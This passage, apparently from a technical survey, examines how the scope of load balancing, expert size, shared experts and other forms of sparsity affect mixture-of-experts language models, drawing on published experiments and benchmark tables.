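The random sample produced 98% of the improvement in the shorter training runs and 91% in the longer ones. This is strong evidence that variety matters much more than the number of tokens. The shuffling step in BASE layers relies on the same principle.

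Weakening narrow balancing closed little of the gap with wide balancing. Lowering the narrow weight from 0.008 to 0.004 reduced perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and a weight of 0.001 gave 8.159, while wide balancing at the original weight reached 8.038. A weaker narrow loss still discourages specialization when a sequence comes from one domain, and it does less to keep all the experts in use.

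Qiu and colleagues also changed the scope partway through training runs of 100,000 steps:

| Scope during training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Even switching from narrow to wide scope after a tenth of training recovered only about half of the difference. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the routing of tokens to experts becoming fixed early. Switching from wide to narrow scope halfway through training was worse, leaving the model almost as bad as one that used narrow scope throughout.

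### Scope compared with balancing method

Researchers have often changed the scope of balancing along with the method, which complicates comparisons between a balancing loss and an adjustable bias. DeepSeek's study of specialization, for example, compared two 16-billion-parameter models on three domains from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. One model used a balancing loss within each sequence, and the other used biases that responded to expert use across the whole batch. For each expert and domain, DeepSeek divided the expert's actual load by its load under even use. These ratios differed more between domains in the bias-based model, across all its layers.

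That result could come from the bias or from the wider scope. DeepSeek therefore trained smaller models with a balancing loss over the whole batch, and compared their prediction loss on held-out text:

| Model size | Loss within each sequence | Loss over the batch | Bias over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The two methods performed equally well when they balanced load over the same scope. This control measured prediction performance, so it only indirectly supports the idea that scope also caused the difference in specialization.

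Qiu and colleagues varied both factors in their 3.4-billion-parameter model:

| Scope | Perplexity with balancing loss | Perplexity with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sequences | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 sequences | 8.038 | 8.080 |

Widening the scope lowered perplexity by 0.129 with the loss and 0.441 with the bias. At wide scope, the methods differed by only 0.042. At narrow scope, the bias was much worse than the loss, so an adjustable bias does not prevent the harm from balancing narrowly. The comparison between methods is imperfect because the bias-based models also calculated the router's scores with a sigmoid instead of a softmax.

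Falke and colleagues tested scope more systematically, with 98 combinations of method, scope and strength. The scope ranged from one sequence to all 64 in the batch. The methods included the loss, the bias, BASE-style assignment and Sinkhorn routing, which repeatedly rescales the scores until the loads are nearly equal. They trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, four active per token.

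With a scope of one sequence, weakening the balancing loss increased specialization by language but left more experts underused, in an almost direct trade-off. Wider scopes allowed more specialization at the same level of use, accompanied by lower prediction loss. When the scope was sufficiently wide, the choice among the four methods mattered little. Falke and colleagues found scope similarly important in a model with 9.6 billion parameters. They tested the bias only at the widest scope, so the evidence that narrow scope harms it comes from Qiu and colleagues.

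Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. They applied it only to the half of the tokens that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the model learn the routing for the rest, such as digits and punctuation. This partly fixed routing gave a lower prediction loss than any learned router they tested. Applying the reserved routing to every token gave the worst result. Separate experts for domains can therefore be useful, but languages with different scripts are much easier to separate than biology and history in the same language.

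These studies are good evidence that scope explains more than the choice between loss and bias. That choice can still matter in a particular setup, as it did in Teng and colleagues' tests.

### Why balancing hides what tokens have in common

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical account of what narrow balancing may do to the router. They write each hidden state as

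hₜ = μ + ξₜ

where μ is the part that all the tokens share and ξₜ is what distinguishes token t. The ξₜ average to zero over the tokens. In place of the usual balancing loss, they use the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even distribution:

L = ‖(1/T) Σₜ softmax(Whₜ) − 1/N‖²

Here W is the router's matrix, T is the number of tokens, and 1/N stands for a vector with that value for every expert. When all the scores are close to zero, the softmax is nearly linear. An expert's probability is then about 1/N plus 1/N times the gap between its score and the average score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the contributions of ξₜ and leaves only those of μ. If mᵢ is the score that μ alone gives expert i, and m̄ is the average of these scores, then

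L ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The loss is lowest when μ gives every expert the same score. Adding an equal amount to every score doesn't change which experts rank highest, so the shared part of the hidden states no longer affects routing.

For example, suppose two tokens have hidden states (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), so μ = (2, 0), and the router's rows are (0.5, 1) for expert 1 and (0.1, −1) for expert 2. The first token's scores for experts 1 and 2 are 1.1 and 0.1, and the second token's are 0.9 and 0.3, so both tokens go to expert 1. If training changes the first number in each row to 0.3, the scores become 0.7 and 0.5 for the first token and 0.5 and 0.7 for the second. The tokens now go to different experts, and only the second coordinate, where they differ, determines which expert each one goes to.

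In a sequence of code, features that mark the text as code appear throughout, so they belong largely to μ, and balancing within the sequence makes the router ignore them. In a mixed batch, the same features distinguish some tokens from others and belong to ξₜ, so balancing over the batch lets the router use them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest their result could explain why Qiu and colleagues found so little specialization when balancing had a narrow scope. They add that the shared part changes from one small batch to the next, which may make it harder for the router to find informative directions.

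The proof falls well short of fully explaining narrow-scope training. It assumes scores close to zero, a router trained only for balance, and a simplified loss that ignores the counts of selected experts. A real router also learns to improve predictions, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect it to weaken shared directions rather than ignore them completely. The proof also doesn't explain why narrow scope hurt the bias-based models in Qiu and colleagues' tests, because the bias update doesn't train W.

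Evidence from trained models is consistent with the account but doesn't isolate the cause. In gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model trained with a balancing loss, hidden states within a sequence became more alike in deeper layers, and the router responded less to their main shared direction. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no such suppression in Trinity Mini, which was trained without a balancing loss. But Trinity Mini was also trained with a different optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different balancing scopes and compare how their routers respond to shared directions.

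### An earlier trial with the opposite result

In 2022, Google researchers developing ST-MoE, a family of sparse models, balanced tokens in groups of about two to eight sequences. In a multilingual version, the router sent English, Japanese, French and Chinese tokens to the same experts. The researchers reasoned, much as Qiu and colleagues did later, that a small group contains only a few languages, so balancing within it encourages every expert to handle every language. But when they tried a global balancing loss, it usually worsened both the balance and the model's performance.

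One likely reason is that ST-MoE capped the number of tokens per expert. Balancing across the whole batch lets a French sequence favour a few experts, but the cap then stops those experts from processing some of its tokens. Qiu and colleagues' models dropped no tokens. Falke and colleagues found that as such caps became stricter, the best results shifted from models with high specialization to models that used their experts evenly and had little specialization.

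ST-MoE also had a different architecture and task. Its encoder read text with pieces missing and its decoder filled them in, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token. ST-MoE mentions the global loss too briefly to show which difference mattered most. Its result is a reason to doubt that balancing over a wide scope helps in every system, but it doesn't outweigh the later controlled comparisons for models that drop no tokens.

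The same researchers thought small groups made multilingual training unstable because the mix of languages varied so much from group to group. *EMO* (2026), which restricts each document to a pool of experts, also needed global balancing for stable training.

### What wide scope costs and what it leaves unsolved

With wide scope, a processor's share of the batch can use experts unevenly, which slows training. In Qiu and colleagues' 43-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.55 seconds with narrow scope and 1.64 seconds with wide scope, an increase of 5.8%. Communication accounted for about one percentage point of the increase, and uneven local loads for most of the rest. Adding a narrow balancing loss at 1% of the main loss's weight cut the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795. A weak narrow loss can therefore recover much of the lost speed while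 keeping most of the benefit of wide scope.

DeepSeek identified a similar problem that can arise after training. If users send the model mostly one kind of text, the experts used most for that text become overloaded. DeepSeek responded by running extra copies of busy experts.

Wide scope also leaves a flaw in the balancing loss itself. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, show that uneven routing can have a *lower* loss than even routing. Suppose two experts share six tokens and the router selects one expert for each. For two tokens, it gives expert 1 a probability of 1. For the other four, it gives expert 1 a probability of 0.4 and expert 2 a probability of 0.6. Expert 1 receives only a third of the tokens, but its average probability is 0.6. The loss is

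2 × (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.93

This is below 1, the value for even use. The router has reduced the loss by giving the underused expert more probability without selecting it more often. The arithmetic is the same whether the six tokens come from one sequence or a whole batch.

Tao and colleagues observed symptoms consistent with the example in a 48-layer model with 64 experts per layer, trained with balancing within each sequence. With α = 0.05, the balancing loss summed over the layers fell from 46.9 to 41.3, where even use would give 47. Meanwhile, the load on the busiest expert rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average, and predictions became worse. A copy that continued from an earlier checkpoint with α = 0.005 kept improving and stayed about as balanced as before. This result comes from one configuration, and they did not establish that the router was using the exact pattern in the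 example. But it shows that the balancing loss can fall even as routing becomes less balanced.

Even a whole batch may be too small or too uniform to balance over. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) proposes a loss that encourages even use of experts over the entire training distribution, on the grounds that balancing every small batch can hurt performance. In an extreme case, Hou and Yurtsever trained on code alone, so every batch contained only one domain.

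Many recent developers have moved away from balancing load over small groups of tokens. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a global-batch loss, which its developers chose partly to encourage specialization. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 also uses a global-batch loss, while Kimi-VL, like DeepSeek-V3, uses bias-based balancing. Early systems such as OpenMoE calculated the loss on micro-batches. If an older model sends different domains to much the same experts, the cause may therefore be how its developers balanced it, and its routing doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models in general fail to separate domains.

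## Smaller experts and always-active shared experts

Balancing controls how evenly a router uses the experts, but the size and number of the experts limit how finely the router can divide the work. To make experts more specialized, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, proposed replacing the standard layer's few large experts with many small ones and adding shared experts that process every token. Later studies have mostly found that smaller experts improve a model up to a point, but their findings on shared experts conflict.

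### The DeepSeekMoE design

When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives tokens on many unrelated subjects and has to store knowledge about all of them in the same weights. Dai and colleagues split each expert into m smaller ones and select m times as many per token. With m = 4, an expert with 4,000 hidden units becomes four experts with 1,000 each, and a router that selected two experts now selects eight. The experts' total parameters and computation per token stay the same.

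The other problem is that several experts may learn the same thing, because tokens on different subjects require some of the same processing. Load balancing makes some of this duplication unavoidable. Suppose a layer has 16 experts, selects two per token and uses them all equally. Each expert then processes an eighth of the tokens. If every token needs a certain operation from that layer's experts, at least eight of them must be able to perform it. A single shared expert could do it for all tokens, leaving the routed experts free to learn other things.

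Earlier systems had used always-active experts for engineering reasons. Dai and colleagues used them to collect common knowledge, and reduced the number of selected routed experts to keep computation constant. The layer's output becomes

y = Σₛ Eₛ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the first sum runs over the shared experts and the second over the selected routed experts. The router's weights, gᵢ, scale only the routed experts, so a shared expert always contributes at full strength.

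### What more combinations make possible

A router that selects 2 of 16 experts can choose among

16 × 15 / 2 = 120

combinations. If each expert is a quarter of the size and the router selects 8 of 64, the number rises to 4,426,165,368 at the same cost. Making one of the 64 a shared expert leaves 7 of 63 to select, which gives 553,270,671 combinations, exactly an eighth as many.

More combinations let the router match experts to tokens more precisely. If only half of what an expert has learned is useful for a token, the coarse layer must still run the whole expert. The fine-grained layer can run two of the four pieces and use the remaining computation for pieces of other experts. A piece can also specialize in one kind of input instead of handling everything the original expert did.

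But this count is only an upper limit on how many combinations the router uses. If the router always selected the four pieces of an original expert together, with equal weights, their outputs would add up to a multiple of the original expert's output. The layer would then use only 120 of its 4.4 billion combinations and would be no more specialized than before the split. Even a router that used billions of combinations might choose them by spelling or position in the sentence instead of subject. Experiments therefore have to test whether training produces specialized experts.

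### How small experts should be

Dai and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens and compared their design with GShard, an earlier one from Google that selects two large experts per token. The table gives each model's loss on the Pile and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The last model in the table runs all its experts on every token.

| Model | Active experts | Expert parameters | Active expert parameters | Pile loss | TriviaQA |
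|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 1.89B | 0.24B | 1.867 | 10.2% |
| GShard, experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 2.83B | 0.35B | 1.808 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared, 7 of 63 routed | 1.89B | 0.24B | 1.808 | 16.6% |
| All experts active | 16 of 16 | 1.89B | 1.89B | 1.806 | 16.5% |

With both smaller experts and shared experts, DeepSeekMoE matched a GShard model that had 50% more expert parameters, and nearly matched a model that used every expert. In separate tests, adding a shared expert to GShard improved results on most benchmarks, and splitting each expert into two and then four smaller ones improved overall performance further.

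*OLMoE* reports a similar test without shared experts, keeping total and active parameters fixed. Moving from 8 experts with one active to 32 with four active improved scores by about 10% on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Moving to 64 experts with eight active added only 1–2%, although the number of possible combinations of active experts rose from 35,960 to 4.4 billion. The benefit does not grow in proportion to the number of combinations.

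Part of the first gain may have another cause. In more than 2,000 training runs, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (*Slicing and Dicing*, 2026) found that models with one active expert perform worse than expected from the trend for other expert sizes. They suggest that selecting a single expert prevents the router from learning to compare experts, because each token updates only one row of the router's matrix.

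The same study examined the number of experts separately from their size. With computation fixed, adding experts kept improving performance, even when a layer held 128 times as many expert parameters as it used per token. The best expert size depended mostly on the number of active parameters. With 50 million, the best experts were a quarter to a half as wide as an ordinary feed-forward network, and with 300 million they were an eighth as wide or less. Li, Rothermel and colleagues also divided an ordinary network into smaller parts that all ran on every token. This made performance worse, so the benefit of splitting depends on the router being able to choose among the parts.

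Experts can also be too small. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that splitting each expert into eight worked best, and that with 16 the routing overhead outweighed the benefit. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) held total and active parameters fixed. In the larger of its two models, loss was lowest with 128 experts, eight of them active. It was 1.04% higher with 64 experts and 0.58% higher with 512.

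### Measuring specialization in a small model

Better predictions do not show that smaller experts are more specialized. Falke and colleagues designed the MoE Routing Testbed for experiments that need little compute, and it measures specialization separately from prediction quality. Its standard model has 50 million active parameters and trains on about 10.5 billion tokens from eight language editions of Wikipedia.

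The testbed combines routing purity, the average fraction of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, with a measure of how fully the model uses its experts:

utilization = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the load and N is the number of experts. Utilization is 1 when all experts carry equal loads. If four experts carry 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the load, utilization is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55. The first expert carries 45 percentage points more than an even share of 25%, and this excess does not count because it corresponds to unused capacity in the other experts. A developer can therefore check whether a change that increases specialization does so only by leaving some experts idle.

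Falke and colleagues used the testbed to compare the standard model, which selects 4 of 32 experts, with versions that split each expert into two or four smaller ones. As the experts became smaller, the models with the lowest loss had higher purity and lower utilization. This suggests that fine-grained models benefit from weaker balancing, perhaps because an idle small expert wastes less capacity than an idle large one. They tested fewer balancing settings with the smallest experts and did not test shared experts.

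It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary training text. Across 98 configurations, a combined score for purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with loss on the eight languages, so models with higher scores usually had lower loss. When Falke and colleagues trained the same configurations on a standard mixture of web text and other sources, the correlation was only −0.28. They attribute the difference to noise and to uneven domains in the standard mixture. Another possibility is that separating languages is a poor guide to how a model should divide English text.

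### Whether the routed experts are redundant

Dai and colleagues tested specialization by disabling experts. For each token, they blocked a fraction of the routed experts, starting with those the router scored highest, and let the router select from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with the enlarged GShard model because both had a loss of 1.808 with no experts blocked. As they blocked more experts, DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster than the GShard model's.

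They interpret this as evidence that DeepSeekMoE's experts are less redundant. Blocking an expert should do little harm if another has learned the same thing and can take over.

However, the result has other possible explanations. The GShard model had 50% more expert parameters, so it had more capacity left after losing the same fraction of experts. The router's weights may also have contributed, because DeepSeekMoE applies the softmax to all routed experts and does not rescale the weights of those it selects. If the top expert has a weight of 0.30 and its replacement 0.02, blocking the top expert removes most of that contribution even if both experts compute the same thing. Performance would drop more from this in a model whose router weights are more uneven, however much its experts overlap.

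The two models also differed in expert size and in whether they had a shared expert, so the test can't show which change mattered. Because the test measured average loss on general text, it shows at most that the preferred experts are necessary for prediction overall. They could be hard to replace because of their role in grammar, even if they have no connection to any subject.

Removing small experts sometimes does little harm. Engmann and colleagues zeroed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE, starting with the highest-weighted, and measured the loss at 500 token positions. In five of the six layers they tested, removing seven experts raised the average loss by less than 0.09. In the last layer it rose by 0.43, but the median increase was still below 0.02. At the worst-affected 5% of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6, which means that the correct token became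 about 14 times less likely. Removing that layer's experts therefore had a large effect on a few tokens and little effect on most. The test changed only one layer at a time, so it does not contradict DeepSeekMoE's result, but it shows that having many small experts does not by itself make each one necessary for most tokens.

### What shared experts learn

Dai and colleagues also disabled DeepSeekMoE's shared expert and selected one more routed expert in its place to keep computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, well above the 2.060 of an ordinary model with a tenth of the parameters. They concluded that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack.

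The model clearly depends on its shared expert, but the size of the increase is weak evidence about what that expert has learned. A shared expert contributes at full strength, whereas the extra routed expert is the one the router ranks eighth. The eight highest weights can't add up to more than 1, so the eighth can't exceed 1/8. Routed experts could learn larger outputs to compensate, but the swap still replaces a component that every token has used throughout training with one that the router scores as a poor match.

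*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this imbalance by training matched models with and without shared experts. Each had 498 million parameters and 66 experts per layer, eight of them active. In the model with shared experts, two of those eight were shared. Zeroing a shared expert raised perplexity much more than zeroing a routed one, both early and late in training. Replacing the router in a single early or middle layer with random selection did much less harm to the model with shared experts than to the one without.

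Those layers relied so heavily on the shared experts that it mattered less which routed experts ran. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that this makes good combinations harder to find, because different choices have similar effects on the output. In the model without shared experts, the damage from random selection grew steadily during training. In the model with them, it barely grew between 20% and 50% of the way through, which they interpret as slower specialization. Shared experts were meant to have the opposite effect. But the damage measures only how much the choice of expert affects predictions, so routed experts could still have learned distinct things that had little effect on the output. Some routed experts also remain busy in every subject even when the model has a shared expert, so adding one does not remove all common work from the others.

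### Whether shared experts improve performance

Several studies favour shared experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that models with shared experts clearly outperformed models without them, and that the exact proportion of shared experts mattered little near the best value. DeepSeekMoE's results also varied little, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four shared experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the best proportion was small and fell from 16.7% to 8.3% as the training budget grew. It recommends a single shared expert.

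*OLMoE* reports the opposite result. Its developers compared a layer that selected 4 of 32 routed experts with one that had a shared expert and selected 3 of 31. The version with a shared expert performed only slightly worse. The developers note that using a shared expert reduced the number of possible expert combinations from 35,960 to 4,495, and suggest that this loss of flexibility cancelled the benefit of separating common knowledge. They would prefer the model to learn which experts should be active most often, but the balancing loss prevents this.

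In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues also found that models with shared experts performed comparably to or worse than models without them. This held in every setting they tried, across several shared-expert sizes and with computation kept fixed. The differences were small compared with the effects of the number and size of experts.

The number of active experts may explain part of the disagreement. Li, Ma and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with six to ten active experts. Shared experts helped when six experts were active, but the advantage shrank or disappeared as that number rose. Without shared experts, going from six to ten active experts lowered perplexity by between 0.87 and 2.23. With two shared experts, the same change lowered perplexity by at most 0.58, and raised it by 0.03 at two of the four sizes.

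Li, Ma and colleagues then changed the routing so that some of the selected experts had low scores and weights close to zero, which left fewer experts with a real influence on each token. With this change, models with shared experts consistently outperformed those without them, and activating more experts helped again. The harm may therefore come from how routers learn alongside a shared expert, which developers can change. This explanation does not cover every result, because OLMoE's shared expert did not help even though only four experts were active.

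*EMO* shows that whether a shared expert helps can also depend on how people use the model. Its developers replaced one of 128 routed experts with a shared one, in models that restricted each document to a pool of 32 experts. They report that this improved performance, with MMLU accuracy rising from 31.9% to 33.6% when all the experts were available. But when they kept only the 8 to 64 experts most relevant to each subject, the version with a shared expert scored 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. After further training on the task, the two versions differed by at most half a point.

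Current models reflect this disagreement. Li's survey treats shared experts as an optional part of the usual 2026 design. DeepSeek-V2, a scaled-up version of the DeepSeekMoE design, kept them, and they also give its processors useful work while tokens travel between machines. EMO's final model has one, which its developers say improves performance, while OLMoE has none, for flexibility. Alibaba's Qwen3 dropped them, and according to Li it relies on balancing across the whole batch to let common abilities develop among the routed experts. But Qwen3 selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so perfectly even use would limit each expert to one token in 16, and the experts would still have to divide or duplicate any work that every token needs.

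## Whether expert sparsity costs performance at the largest scale

Developers disagree about shared experts, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all build their largest open models to use only a few percent of their parameters on each token. Expert routing is one form of sparsity, which means skipping most of the computation a model could do. Other forms set most weights to zero, keep most neurons inactive, or let each token attend to only a few earlier ones. Models with expert routing have come close to the best closed models, but some of them also use sparse attention. The evidence therefore does not show that expert routing is the only form of sparsity that can match the performance of the strongest models available.

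### The largest disclosed models

The table shows how sparse these designs have become. The figures for DeepSeek-V4 come from DeepSeek, those for Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, and those for Qwen3.8 from Alibaba's Qwen team. The cloud company Vultr lists Qwen3.8's shared expert. Li's survey gives the expert counts for Qwen3-235B, an earlier model included for comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
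|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 9.4% | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 4.6% | 256 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4T | 95B | 4.0% | 512 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 2 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against confusing the share of active parameters with the share of active experts. Kimi K3 selects 1.8% of its routed experts but uses 3.7% of its parameters, because attention and the shared experts run on every token. The same source reports that Alibaba brought back a shared expert after dropping it in Qwen3, partly to stabilize routing.

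OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is much smaller. It has 117 billion parameters, according to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), and selects 4 of 128 experts.

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that such sparsity is compatible with high performance. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on an index of many benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next open model scored 51.1. Kimi (2026) acknowledges that K3 trails those two closed models overall, but the gap varies by task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, K3 scored 93.5%, between Fable 5's 92.6% and Sol's 94.1%. On CritPt, which tests advanced scientific problem solving, it scored 23.4%, compared with 28.6% for Fable 5 and 32.3% for Sol.

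*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a much smaller open model that shows a similar pattern. The model has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It beat one version of GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use but scored well below the closed models on CritPt.

These gaps don't measure how much sparsity reduces performance, because the developers also used different data, training methods and amounts of computation. It is also unclear whether the closed models are less sparse. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the architectures of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google has described several Gemini models as sparse mixtures of experts without giving their sizes or expert counts. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company is not releasing its weights. The public record therefore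 shows that expert routing works close to the frontier, but not that every leading model uses it.

### Comparisons with dense models

Measuring how much sparsity hurts performance requires a comparison with a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The result depends on whether the two models have the same number of active parameters or the same number of total parameters.

A sparse model clearly outperforms a dense one with the same number of active parameters. *EMO* compares a dense model and a standard mixture-of-experts model, each trained on 130 billion tokens with 1 billion active parameters. The sparse model scored 37.5% on MMLU and averaged 60.1% on nine other multiple-choice tests, compared with 33.0% and 54.1% for the dense model. But the sparse model had 14 billion parameters in total, so the comparison shows that extra parameters help even when each token uses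 few of them. Whether leaving parameters unused for each token hurts performance remains untested here.

Moonshot AI found that this benefit continues at high sparsity. In experiments for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, it held the number of active routed experts at eight while increasing the total. Performance kept improving, according to a figure from Moonshot's report that Guo (2025) reproduces. K2 selects 8 of 384 experts. Google's ST-MoE paper had concluded in 2022 that the gains shrink quickly beyond 256 experts.

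Extra experts still take up memory, and *LatentMoE* (2026) points out that reading their weights and sending tokens between processors can make a model slow even if it needs little computation. LatentMoE compresses each hidden state before sending it to the experts and uses the savings to allow more experts and a higher k. Kimi K3 uses a version of this design that halves the hidden state from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.

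*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter comparison, between sparse and dense models with the same total parameters, training computation and data. It tests models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A sparse model does less work per token, so it can process more tokens with the same computation. At 2 billion parameters, a model with 20% of its parameters active could train on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense one, and its prediction error was slightly lower, by 0.0064 bits per character. A dense model trained with 1.8 times the computation had an error 0.0049 bits lower than the sparse one. Sparse models beat the dense model with equal computation only when between about 15% and 48% of their parameters were active.

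In that comparison, the sparse model saw more text. To equalize the data as well, Li, Xuyang and colleagues gave the sparse models only the text the dense model had seen and repeated it until the computation matched. The sparse models still had lower prediction error, but some benchmark scores fell sharply. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models, alongside a dense model that had 1.9 times the computation.

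| Test | Dense, 1.9 times the computation | Sparse, new text | Sparse, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.26 | 32.92 | 24.57 |
| CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test | 31.23 | 31.62 | 32.11 |
| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | 58.02 | 60.01 | 56.07 |
| GSM8K | 13.34 | 15.54 | 11.22 |

MMLU questions have four options, so the sparse model trained on repeated text did no better than guessing. The dense model used almost twice as much computation, so the benchmark comparison is not a test of whether sparse models perform better with strictly equal resources. That claim therefore rests on prediction error.

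At all three sizes, the best share of active parameters was about 20%, far above the 3–5% in the largest current models. Those models would be too sparse for their total size if the result carried over, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. A dense model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need roughly 33 times as much computation per token, so V4-Pro's training compute would cover only about 1 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. That is less than one token per parameter, compared with about ten for the dense 7-billion-parameter model in the study. A dense model trained on so little data would probably perform worse than a very sparse one.

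Abnar and colleagues found that the best degree of sparsity rises with model size. Li, Xuyang and colleagues attribute that finding to undertrained models and less carefully optimized designs. Their own largest models had 7 billion parameters, so the disagreement is unresolved for models hundreds of times larger.

### How much the selected experts matter

Trained models can often use fewer experts per token than their developers chose and lose little accuracy. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cut the routed experts per token in Qwen3.5-397B from ten to five without retraining. Accuracy on 2,000 test items fell from 89.45% to 87.35%. With a better choice of the method's second setting, it fell only to 88.90%, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance. In a 35-billion-parameter model, going from eight experts to four lowered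 accuracy from 81.65% to 77.00%, or to 81.30% with the best setting. The best setting differed between the two models, so some of the recovery may come from trying several values on the same test. Still, the sixth to tenth experts seem to contribute little to the larger model's accuracy.

Expert routing also makes training less stable. While training V4, DeepSeek repeatedly saw the prediction loss jump, and traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. Routing seemed to make these extremes worse. DeepSeek solved the problem partly by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's weights. This made training about 20% slower while it was in use, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. It reports no loss of performance but cannot fully explain why the method works.

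### Sparse weights and activations

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a much more severe constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

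Gao and colleagues made their models sparse so that they would be easier to understand. On 20 simple coding tasks, the part of the network needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with similar prediction loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, and the team considers them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

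Much of the difference between sparse weights and expert routing is in how efficiently hardware handles them. In principle, multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by a vector takes only 1,000 multiplications if just 1,000 of the matrix's million weights are nonzero. But processors built for full matrices gain little from this when the nonzero weights are scattered instead of grouped in blocks. An expert is a full block, so the processor can skip the unselected experts and run the selected ones at normal speed. Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero.

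Besides the hardware problem, many neurons in the weight-sparse models stopped contributing during training, which a better training method might prevent. Making the model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both its capability and its interpretability. The experiment therefore shows that one current method is very inefficient, but it doesn't establish that every kind of weight sparsity would be equally so. Gao and colleagues also suggest building mixture-of-experts models whose experts have sparse weights.

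Activation sparsity makes most neurons output zero on a given token without pruning the weights. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the layer's result, so the processor could skip its outgoing weights. Activation sparsity resembles expert routing at the scale of single neurons, except that the processor must usually compute part of the layer to determine which neurons are inactive.

There is little evidence on how much activation sparsity hurts performance. Gao and colleagues allowed one activation in four to be nonzero, but they combined this with extreme weight sparsity, so the effect of activation sparsity alone can't be determined from their results. Both forms of sparsity can also be combined with experts. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026), for example, looks for inactive neurons inside each expert. DeepSeek-V4's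 experts use SwiGLU, a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero, so skipping their neurons would mean treating small values as zero.

### Sparse attention and lookup tables

Besides expert routing, sparse attention is the clearest example of sparsity that works near the frontier. In about half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's layers, the model compresses each group of four earlier tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to only 1,024 of these entries and the 128 most recent tokens. A context of 1 million tokens has 250,000 entries, so each new token attends to about 0.4% of them. Most other layers compress the context much more heavily and attend to all the compressed entries.

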